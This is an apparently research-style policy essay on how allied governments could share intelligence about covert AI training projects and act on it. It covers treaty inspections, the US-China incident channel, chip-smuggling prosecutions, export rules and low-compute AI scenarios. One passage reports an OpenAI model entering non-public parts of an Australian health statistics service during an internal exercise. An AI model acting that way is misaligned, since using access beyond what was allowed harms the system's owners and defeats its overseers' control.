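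Accurate evidence can also serve the interests of the country that supplies it. In January 2018 Israeli agents removed about half a ton of files from a secret archive in Iran. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reports that the files revealed nuclear facilities and equipment the IAEA had not known about. Common Dreams' *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA*, an opinion piece from the opposing side, traces the Board's June 2025 resolution against Iran to Israeli intelligence on three undisclosed sites. Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the vote. On 20 June Iran complained to the United Nations that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, had undermined the agency's impartiality.

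The two accounts disagree about almost everything else, but both say the agency first learned of some sites from Israeli intelligence. A government with an AI laboratory on its territory might likewise fear that an inspection report would help an attacker choose targets, and refuse access even if it had nothing to hide. Responsible Statecraft's *What do we actually know about Iran's nuclear program?* reports that the agency also stopped its own checks of Iranian sites when Israel attacked and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

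An international body can protect itself by never relying on intelligence alone. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA combines intelligence with countries' own declarations, inspection results, commercial satellite images and trade databases. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concludes that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence services and inspectors, but that arms control cannot be verified effectively without it.

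### Article X of the draft treaty

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out how an AI body would receive intelligence and act on it. An Information Consolidation division would collect evidence from member states and whistleblowers, and would have to protect state and commercial secrets. The division would be part of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the treaty's technical work. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would sit above it.

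The body would have no spies of its own. Each country would use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals collection, and promise not to interfere with other countries' means or deliberately hide activities from them. The wording of these promises comes from Cold War arms treaties. Members may help search for dangerous projects in countries outside the treaty, but they don't have to. Scher and colleagues think fear of superintelligence would be enough to make them search.

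Whistleblowers would have stronger protection than they do under the nuclear treaties. The draft covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and their families. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting a violation, and requires members to offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues also considered paying them, but warned that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

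Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The process would work as follows:

1. The Executive Council considers the evidence and may ask for more.
2. All Council members must agree to the inspection.
3. The host country must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
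4. Inspectors whom both the host and the accuser have approved enter the site. They tell the Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council agreed to change the limit.

The Coalition Technical Body must also give the United States and China all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues believe that both countries would insist on checking compliance for themselves.

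### Would allies contribute on these terms?

If Britain intercepted a call about a hidden training run in China and gave the transcript to the technical body, China would receive a copy and could find out which phone was insecure. Britain would do better to tell only the United States. China would have the same reason not to report what an agent inside an American company had told it. The body would therefore receive little of the intelligence that the two leading powers most needed about each other.

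Whistleblowers would face a similar problem. Under the draft, the body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary, but it also may not withhold information from the United States or China. It is unclear which rule would take precedence if a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project. Reporting anonymously would protect the engineer only if the details of the report did not reveal who wrote it.

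Members would probably still share some intelligence. They could report private groups that frightened both leading powers, or projects in countries outside the treaty. They could also give the body a building's coordinates and let it collect evidence that everyone could see. A commercial satellite image of new cooling equipment could support an inspection request without revealing the intercept that led analysts to the site.

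A better rule would let the country that supplied a report restrict it to a few vetted staff. The United States and China would receive the staff's conclusion and the full results of any inspection, but not the original report. They might object to relying on a conclusion without seeing the report behind it, though they could usually check it against the inspection results. Giving the body its own spies would be harder still. Carnegie and Carson note that governments rarely delegate intelligence collection because they fear it could be turned against them.

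The two powers could start by sharing ways of checking compliance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that research on verifying AI agreements may be especially suitable for such cooperation. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

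### Could a suspect block an inspection?

Under the draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could veto any inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country. The hydropower state in the paper mill case would have no vote, but it could ask one of them to use its veto. Every country that joined the Council later would gain the same power. The Council would also have to discuss the evidence before voting, so a suspect with a seat would learn it was under suspicion even if it then blocked the inspection.

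Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's inspections are much harder to stop. They go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against them within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier procedure might not be enough to get governments to use it.

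Excluding the suspect from the vote would not work well with a Council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. A fixed number of inspections that nobody could veto would be fairer. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, though only at sites listed in advance. If the AI treaty's annual limit of 20 inspections also became a right to carry them out, both powers would accept the same intrusion, and the limit would still prevent endless searches.

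With so few inspections, members would have to choose sites carefully. In the watch-list example, 20 inspections of sites named in a single report would find about two covert projects, while 15 would cover every site named in two independent reports and find five. The Information Consolidation division might be most useful for working out which reports were really independent, if members trusted it with enough detail about their sources.

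The 24-hour deadline is fast for diplomacy but slow for some AI projects. It begins only after the Council has agreed, and by then the paper mill might already have passed the draft's limit on training. Guards searching departing lorries would not stop anyone from sending the finished model over a network, but they would probably catch an attempt to remove 8,000 chips. An unmonitored cluster of that size would itself break the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

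### The US–China incident channel

The arrangement that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is much more modest. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

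Five days later the White House announced a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical, though the Americans call AI "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

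Bessent said that each government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions the kind of accident this might cover, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If a model did that to a Chinese government system, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent a crisis.

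A warning of this kind avoids most of the disclosure dilemma, because the government sending it would be describing an accident in its own country and would not have to reveal a spy or an intercept. The government might still hesitate, because the report could embarrass a company or expose weak systems to a rival.

The channel between the United States and China is less suited to sharing intelligence about violations. The two countries have not publicly agreed on any limit for it to enforce, and neither has publicly committed to reporting hidden projects or admitting inspectors. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese training run and reported it through the channel, it would mainly be warning the people running it.

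By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. They had planned another round of talks for that month but had not announced a separate date. The talks could still be useful for intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could presumably learn about American AI in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but say little.

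The channel could eventually carry warnings about private groups that threaten both countries, such as criminals training a dangerous model in a Chinese data centre. Washington would have to reveal enough for Chinese police to find the group, but it might be more willing to do that than to reveal intelligence in a case against the Chinese government.

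## How does a shared warning about AI become action?

A shared warning leads to action when someone with power over part of the AI project it describes decides to use that power. That could be a licensing officer, a cloud company, a prosecutor or a president, and each needs a different kind of proof. Allies can agree that a warning is true but disagree about what to do, as the United States and Israel did over a Syrian reactor in 2007. Meanwhile, a training run may finish before anyone is ready to act.

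### From a private protest to an air strike

The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe. National laws differ, so the entries on proof and sources describe only general tendencies.

| Response | Who decides | Proof needed | Does the source survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Foreign ministry or head of government | Enough to make a denial difficult | At risk, because the suspect's government learns what the accuser knows |
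| Refusing a licence | Export licensing office | Suspicion in some countries, firm knowledge in others | Usually |
| Detaining goods | Customs or port authority | A ground in local law, such as a false declaration | Often, if inspectors find a reason of their own |
| Closing accounts or cloud access | Bank or provider, or a government that can order it | A breach of the customer's contract, or a legal order | Usually, though the customer notices at once |
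| Public exposure | Political leaders | Enough to convince sceptical governments | Often not |
| Sanctions | Ministers or an official committee, or the UN Security Council | Varies, and may be only a risk of future harm | Usually, unless the target sues |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors, then a court | Proof of a specific offence | Only if other evidence can prove the case |
| Sabotage | Head of government, with intelligence or military chiefs | Whatever convinces them | Possibly, if the failure looks accidental |
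| Force | Head of government, sometimes with the legislature | Whatever convinces them, plus a defence in international law | At risk, especially if leaders publish evidence to justify the attack |

A more severe response does not require more proof. Prosecutors must prove their case in court to imprison a smuggler, but a leader can order an air strike without showing a judge the evidence. A government with a strong suspicion but little evidence may therefore find it easier to sabotage a project than to prosecute anyone involved.

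Even mild responses can expose the source. A private protest reveals to the government behind a project that a foreign service has noticed it. Protests are more useful when the host government did not know about the project, for instance because a private group had rented a data centre on its territory. Refusing a licence reveals less, since the buyer may attribute the refusal to ordinary caution. Banks and cloud providers can close an account within hours, but the customer may move to a competitor, so allies would need to warn several companies at once.

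Allies can act on a warning through sabotage without exposing its source, as long as the damage looks accidental. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges before security researchers identified it in 2010. Large training runs already suffer hardware faults, so a few more might not arouse suspicion. But the saboteurs would probably need access to the project's network, and if the owners discovered that access, the allies would lose the intelligence it provided.

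### The April 2026 cable on distillation

On 24 April 2026 the US State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats around the world to raise the copying of American AI models with foreign officials. The cable concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more powerful one. It mentioned the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). Washington sent a separate protest to Beijing.

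The department wanted to warn governments about the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible follow-up. It argued that such models match the originals only on selected tests and that the copying campaigns deliberately remove security measures. Reuters mentions no request to close accounts, refuse licences or investigate anyone.

There is no public account of what the recipients did. Many Western governments and some Asian ones had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek because of worries about data privacy, so even a new ban would be weak evidence that the cable had worked.

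Recipients had reasons to hesitate. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless, and DeepSeek had previously said it did not intentionally train its V3 model on data generated by OpenAI. The best evidence was probably the American developers' records of suspicious accounts, and those developers would gain if foreign customers avoided cheaper Chinese rivals. Distillation may also breach a developer's terms of use without breaking any law in the recipient's country. A warning meant to produce action should include a step the recipient can lawfully take, such as asking a local cloud provider whether one customer controls a list of suspicious accounts.

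### Why intelligence is not yet evidence

Ministers use intelligence reports to learn what is probably happening. To convict someone, a court needs proof that they committed a particular offence, and the defence must have a chance to challenge that proof. Suppose analysts are 80 per cent sure that the tenant of the paper mill lied about mining cryptocurrency. That may be enough to refuse an export licence, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction in many countries.

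Even conclusive intelligence may be unusable in court. British law generally keeps intercepts made in Britain out of criminal trials, partly to protect the methods behind them. In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge accept an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. If the judge decides a summary would be unfair to the defendant, prosecutors may have to reveal the secret or drop the charge. If the secret came from an ally, originator control gives that ally a say in whether prosecutors can reveal it.

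Investigators can often avoid the problem by treating intelligence as a lead. In the mill case, police would learn from the intercept which holding company to investigate. They would then use ordinary powers to collect the lease, the freight agent's delivery notes and the five film companies' statements to the chip seller, and the court would see only those. This suits chip smuggling because the business records can prove the offence without the intercept. But each country's police can demand only the records within its reach, and they depend on foreign authorities and companies for the rest.

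### A server fraud case in Singapore

In Singapore's best-documented case, police acted on an anonymous tip that did not come from any government, the minister said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day.

The American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Singapore thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Police did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination, and the minister said they had "no visibility beyond our borders". He asked the United States and Malaysia for records that Singapore would need in order to investigate and perhaps prosecute.

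Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it relied on its own fraud law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The main allegation, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), is that three executives of the Aperia Group told suppliers between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers. Prosecutors apparently have to show that this was false, but not that any chip reached China. Allies could act on a tip about AI chips in the same way wherever lying to a supplier is a crime.

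By July 2026 Singapore had charged four companies and four people, blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that those charges involved 917 servers. More than 20 months after the raids, the charges were still allegations, and neither report mentioned a verdict.

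### Megaspeed: three countries and one company

The Singaporean investigation also covered Megaspeed, a cloud computing company that American officials were already investigating. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips. Malaysian police opened a third inquiry in April 2025 in response to American allegations of smuggling through Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

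Singapore and the United States seem to have investigated Megaspeed separately for months. At the March 2025 press conference, the Singaporean minister said he would be happy to act on any information the Americans had. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June, when American export officials carried out a check at the company. By then the American inquiry had been running for at least 175 days. The American statement describes the check as joint work with Singaporean police, but does not give the date when Washington first told Singapore about the case.

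Singaporean police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, on the day of the check and took her passport. They wanted to know whether servers sent to Malaysia had then been moved elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent, and on 7 July 2025 the police asked the American authorities to help them get its cooperation. They repeated the request several times, but on 12 November 2026, 493 days after the first request, the Ministry of Home Affairs said it had still received only limited information or assistance. The American statement, issued four days later, did not address the complaint.

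In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. Some American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage, and even a well-founded suspicion of spying would not have proved that anyone lied about a server's destination.

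Malaysia's findings are less clear. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the home minister declined to say whether the authorities had found evidence for the allegations. The trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate. In November 2026, 19 months after the police inquiry began, the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

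The United States chose a response that needed less proof than a prosecution. On 23 November 2026 it moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that a committee from several departments made the decision because of a "significant risk" of diversion, though the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to sell the seven companies anything covered by American export controls, and officials will normally refuse it. The criminal investigation continues.

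The quickest response came from a company. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, 17 months before the government blacklisted Megaspeed. The American statement does not give Nvidia's reason or the number of chips Megaspeed had already received. Even so, a coalition that wants to stop deliveries quickly should probably talk to the seller before it tries to build a case that would satisfy a court, if it can do so without exposing a source.

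The day after the blacklisting, Singapore's prime minister said that his country and America were working on a way to share information so that America could "do its own enforcement". Asked about American help, he said that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore is outside the Export Enforcement Five, whose members already exchange investigative information. Malaysia also said that it was working with Singapore and the United States, but publicity about smuggling was hurting its data-centre industry. Bankers said that about half of financing deals for planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Losses on that scale give a trading hub a reason to investigate quietly or less thoroughly.

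### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

Smuggling investigations are slow because officials must establish what one company did with particular servers. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 instead restricts a whole class of customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

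Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a job between sites. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a customer with 760 H100s could still reach their draft treaty's limit on training runs in about 15 days.

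The requirement applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the chips will serve such customers. Allied intelligence could supply that knowledge, but only if a government were willing to share it with the exporter. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, and the resulting records could help allies later. The rule would not cover the paper mill, despite its 8,000 chips, if the tenant's parent company came from an unrestricted country.

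A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers more likely to let chips be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, which is long enough to complete many training runs. The rule also removes an export-control category for model weights that the Biden administration created. A government that wanted to block a transfer of weights would therefore need another basis, such as the letter the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June.

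The Commerce Department threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter licensing. Such threats may persuade a government to police its ports, but they also give it another reason not to report smuggling. Singapore and the United States soon agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

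### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In the spring of 2007, Israel showed the United States photographs from inside a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence agencies checked the photographs against their own information and agreed with Israel that Syria was building a nuclear reactor with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it.

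Bush refused. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), he explains that the agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities it would need. He did not think he could justify attacking a sovereign country on that basis, and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq had made such a judgement harder to defend. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under international inspection, with force as a possible last resort.

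Olmert thought publicity would give Syria time to protect the site or delay inspectors. Bombing the reactor once it was running could also have spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018, and its silence may have made it easier for President Assad to avoid retaliating. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

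Israel and the United States agreed on what the building in Syria was, but disagreed about what Syria meant to do with it, how long they could wait and which mistake would be worse. A Syrian bomb could easily have reached Israel, while a wider war would have endangered American troops in neighbouring Iraq. Allies could disagree in the same way over a data centre if they all accepted that it held 50,000 chips but only one felt threatened by the AI model there.

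The case also shows that consulting a partner does not give it a veto. Olmert asked the United States to act, and when it did not, he used Israeli forces. A country that shares intelligence on an AI project should therefore be prepared for the recipient, or another ally with the same facts, to respond in a way it opposes. Originator control would not have helped the Americans, because the photographs were Israel's.

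Israel faced a deadline because bombing the reactor would become more dangerous once it was running. An AI training run has a different deadline, which is when the developer has a finished model and can copy it elsewhere. Destroying the data centre after that would prevent further training there, but any copies elsewhere would still work.

### Sixty-five days against a ninety-day run

Suppose a covert training run lasts 90 days, one ally discovers it on the first day, and a second ally can stop it. Clearing the intelligence for release takes 10 days, and preparing a tear-line report takes 5. The second ally then needs 20 days to assess the report and 30 more to obtain legal authority. If each step starts only after the previous one ends, the process takes 65 days. The table compares this timeline with that of a coalition that has settled as much as possible beforehand. All the figures are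 assumptions.

| Step | No prior agreement | Prior agreement | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing release | 10 days | 1 day | A list of details that partners may pass on without asking |
| Tear-line report | 5 days | 1 day | Writing it together with the secret report |
| Partner's assessment | 20 days | 10 days | Shared definitions and technical experts already cleared to help |
| Legal authority | 30 days | 3 days | A law that permits a temporary order on stated grounds |
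| Total | 65 days | 15 days | |

Without prior agreement, the allies can stop the run only if they discover it in the first 25 days. If discovery is equally likely on any day of the run, they have about a 28 per cent chance of acting in time. With prior agreement, they can discover it as late as day 75, and the chance rises to about 83 per cent.

Stopping a project before it finishes training may not prevent the model from being built, because its developers will have saved copies along the way and could carry on somewhere else. A project running at a steady pace will have done 72 per cent of its training by day 65, compared with only about 17 per cent by day 15.

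Governments can save the most time by preparing legal authority in advance, which they can do without revealing any secrets. Even without a new law, the second ally's lawyers could start work when the tear-line report arrives instead of waiting for the analysts to finish, which would cut the total from 65 days to 45. The assessment is harder to shorten safely because it is the second ally's chance to catch a forged document or an unreliable informant. A coalition that skipped it would rely on the first ally's judgement alone.

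For small or fast projects, even 15 days is too long. The paper mill would pass the draft treaty's limit in a day and a half. Allies could deal with such a case only by first taking a temporary measure, such as pausing a cloud account for 72 hours, and assessing the evidence during the pause. Delays could also be much longer than 65 days. Singapore's requests over Megaspeed went largely unanswered for more than a year, even though the two governments have long cooperated on law enforcement.

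### When the project breaks no law

Training a powerful model is legal in most places. The country where a project is based has the most options, because it can inspect a building, enforce the terms of a power connection or pass a new law. The hydropower state could check whether the mill's tenant had lied in its application to the energy regulator. If the tenant had told the truth, the state would need an emergency power or a new licensing requirement, and the tenant might challenge either in court.

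Other countries can withhold their goods, money and services from a project without proof that it broke a law. Megaspeed was blacklisted because of a risk, and catch-all controls can also be applied on suspicion. In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property and ban transactions after declaring a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat. These measures are much less effective against a project that needs nothing from abroad.

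International law leaves a similar gap. A government may always respond with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting aid or expelling diplomats. To put pressure on another state, it may also break some of its own obligations, but only if that state has broken an obligation first. Without a treaty restricting AI training, a training run usually breaks no obligation. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would help by making a secret training run a violation.

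The UN Security Council can act even if there has been no violation, as long as it finds a threat to international peace. It can impose sanctions on a project or authorise force, and its decisions bind every member of the United Nations. But the United States and China can each veto them, so this route is realistic mainly against private groups or states without a powerful ally.

The UN Charter permits force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. A training run is not an attack, and it would be hard to argue that an attack was imminent without evidence that someone planned to use the finished model as a weapon. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.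 Covert sabotage is not clearly more lawful, because governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty.

### The risk of escalation

A state that suffers sabotage has to guess the saboteur's purpose. If the power fails at a data centre that serves both an AI laboratory and the armed forces, commanders may fear that an attack is starting. An outage could also cut off hospitals or banks that rent computers in the same building. The state could retaliate against data centres in allied countries, where most of the largest ones are. If both sides were nuclear powers, neither could be sure how far the conflict would escalate.

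Even a successful operation may make the next project harder to find. That project's owners would have reason to divide their chips among several sites, put them underground, or train faster and test less. This is one reason to act early, while refusing a licence or closing an account might still be enough to stop a project.

Reversible measures make mistakes easier to correct. If the suspicion about the mill proved wrong, the allies could return the crates, restore the power and compensate the tenant. A private approach before any public accusation would also give the host government a chance to stop the project without appearing to give in.

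The ally that supplied the tip also faces these risks. If the target works out where the information came from, that ally could face retaliation for a strike it had advised against. Partners could agree in advance on conditions for each kind of project and say openly which operations they would refuse to support. For example, they could allow a report to be used for licensing and inspections but not for targeting. A small country would then know what it was risking before it sent a report, though such an agreement would not have stopped Israel in 2007.

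## What can pooled intelligence do about a project that needs little computing power?

Pooled intelligence could do much less about a project that ran on a handful of chips, because the project would leave far less physical evidence. Allies would depend on people who knew about the project and on its messages, money and code. Training a leading model currently takes thousands of AI chips. Better algorithms, or a design closer to the human brain's, might one day let a small team use ordinary hardware to train general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen.

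### The argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never found and run a large company without human help, however much compute developers add. His evidence that a better algorithm exists is the brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes expects researchers to eventually work out how the brain learns and copy the method in software.

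He guesses that they could then use something like one gaming graphics card to train a machine as capable and as fast as a person. He puts the training compute at about 2 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of what leading language models took in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. That roughly fits the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, at which ten chips would need about 23 days. Ten H100s cost about $310,000 in mid-2025 and draw about 13 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles. The draft treaty would let anyone keep them outside a monitored site, but a training run of that size would still need approval.

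Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known. Knowing the location of every giant data centre would then help governments only slightly. He also expects little warning, because the new approach would look like an obscure academic specialty until two years, or much less, before it surpassed people at nearly everything. He guesses that point is 5 to 25 years away but says nobody knows.

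The hardware estimate depends on how much computation a brain performs. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes put this at no more than 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what a gaming graphics card can do. A reader objected that such cards reach that speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, and that they would imitate a brain far less efficiently because its activity is sparse.

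### Why critics expect more warning

In a comment on Byrnes's essay, someone who appears to be the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that a very different algorithm may be possible but expects an inefficient version to come first. Developers would run that version on a large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model, and it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. Intelligence services would then have a big project to find before the small ones became possible. Byrnes answers that something would have to hold the new approach back after it had begun to work, and he cannot think of anything that would.

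Byrnes compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote. Such a proof might take generations to find and still be elegant. He thinks language models will remain a research aid, like a search engine, while others expect them to discover the new algorithm. If the others are right, the large companies that governments already watch may be the first to have it.

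Language models could also come to need so little computing power that people could train them at home. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' progress at once.

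*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, estimates that the computing power needed to match what other developers have already achieved falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a few unusually inefficient models produced most of that result, and expected the figure to be close to earlier estimates without them.

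Other research suggests that small projects gain less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important inventions in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Most of the improvement came from inventions that help more as training runs grow. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for developers who kept adding compute, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. A cap on compute would therefore hold up better than Scher and colleagues fear.

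Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, can perform about 4 × 10²² operations in a month. The last column of the table shows how long each rate would have to continue before that many operations could match a model that needs 10²⁴ today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, with compute held fixed | 1.9-fold | 5 years |
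| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.9 years |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 14 months |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 9 months |

Even the slowest rate may be too fast, because nearly all of the progress behind it came from the switch to the transformer. Current models also take far more computing power to train than a basement project would have. DeepSeek-V3, which is known for its efficiency, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. On ten chips, the training would have taken about 32 years.

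Byrnes largely agrees about language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He thinks this supports his own view, because it suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best an approach allows, and a new approach might mature just as fast. He concedes that the comparison is not strong evidence. The question is unsettled because nobody has built a brain-like system of this kind, and measurements of language models can't rule one out.

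### What evidence would be left

Scher and colleagues concede that developing an alternative approach might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. If the paper mill project shrank to that size, its nine engineers could keep their ten chips in a back room. They would need neither the film companies nor the 12-megawatt connection, so the recruiter's call would be the only one of the three fragments left.

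| Evidence | For a project with ten H100s | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Gone | Nobody |
| Electricity | Gone, because the load looks like a small workshop's | Nobody |
| Chip orders | Nearly gone, because one small order is unremarkable | Chip sellers |
| Cloud records | Weak, because many honest customers rent as much | Cloud providers |
| Money | Weaker, though salaries and investments may stand out | Banks, tax offices |
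| People | Survives | Employers, universities, border agencies |
| Messages | Survives, if a service knows whom to watch | Signals intelligence services |
| Code and papers | Survives until the work becomes secret | Anyone |
| Insiders | Survives, but there are fewer of them | Police, human intelligence services |

Code and papers may give the earliest clue, because Byrnes expects the decisive ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly. A group that suddenly stopped publishing might also attract attention. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and warned Stalin. But researchers stop publishing for many reasons, and analysts would have to recognise the important paper among thousands. Testing a captured model might not help either. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning,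 so it could fail a test and master the subject later.

Pooling would be more useful against a project that still needed thousands of chips but spread them over many sites. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with 95 per cent accuracy. The accuracy falls when a customer divides the work among several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Suppose a project rented 1,000 chips in 50 lots of 20, spread across ten countries. No provider would see anything odd, but comparing payment accounts across the ten countries might reveal a single customer.

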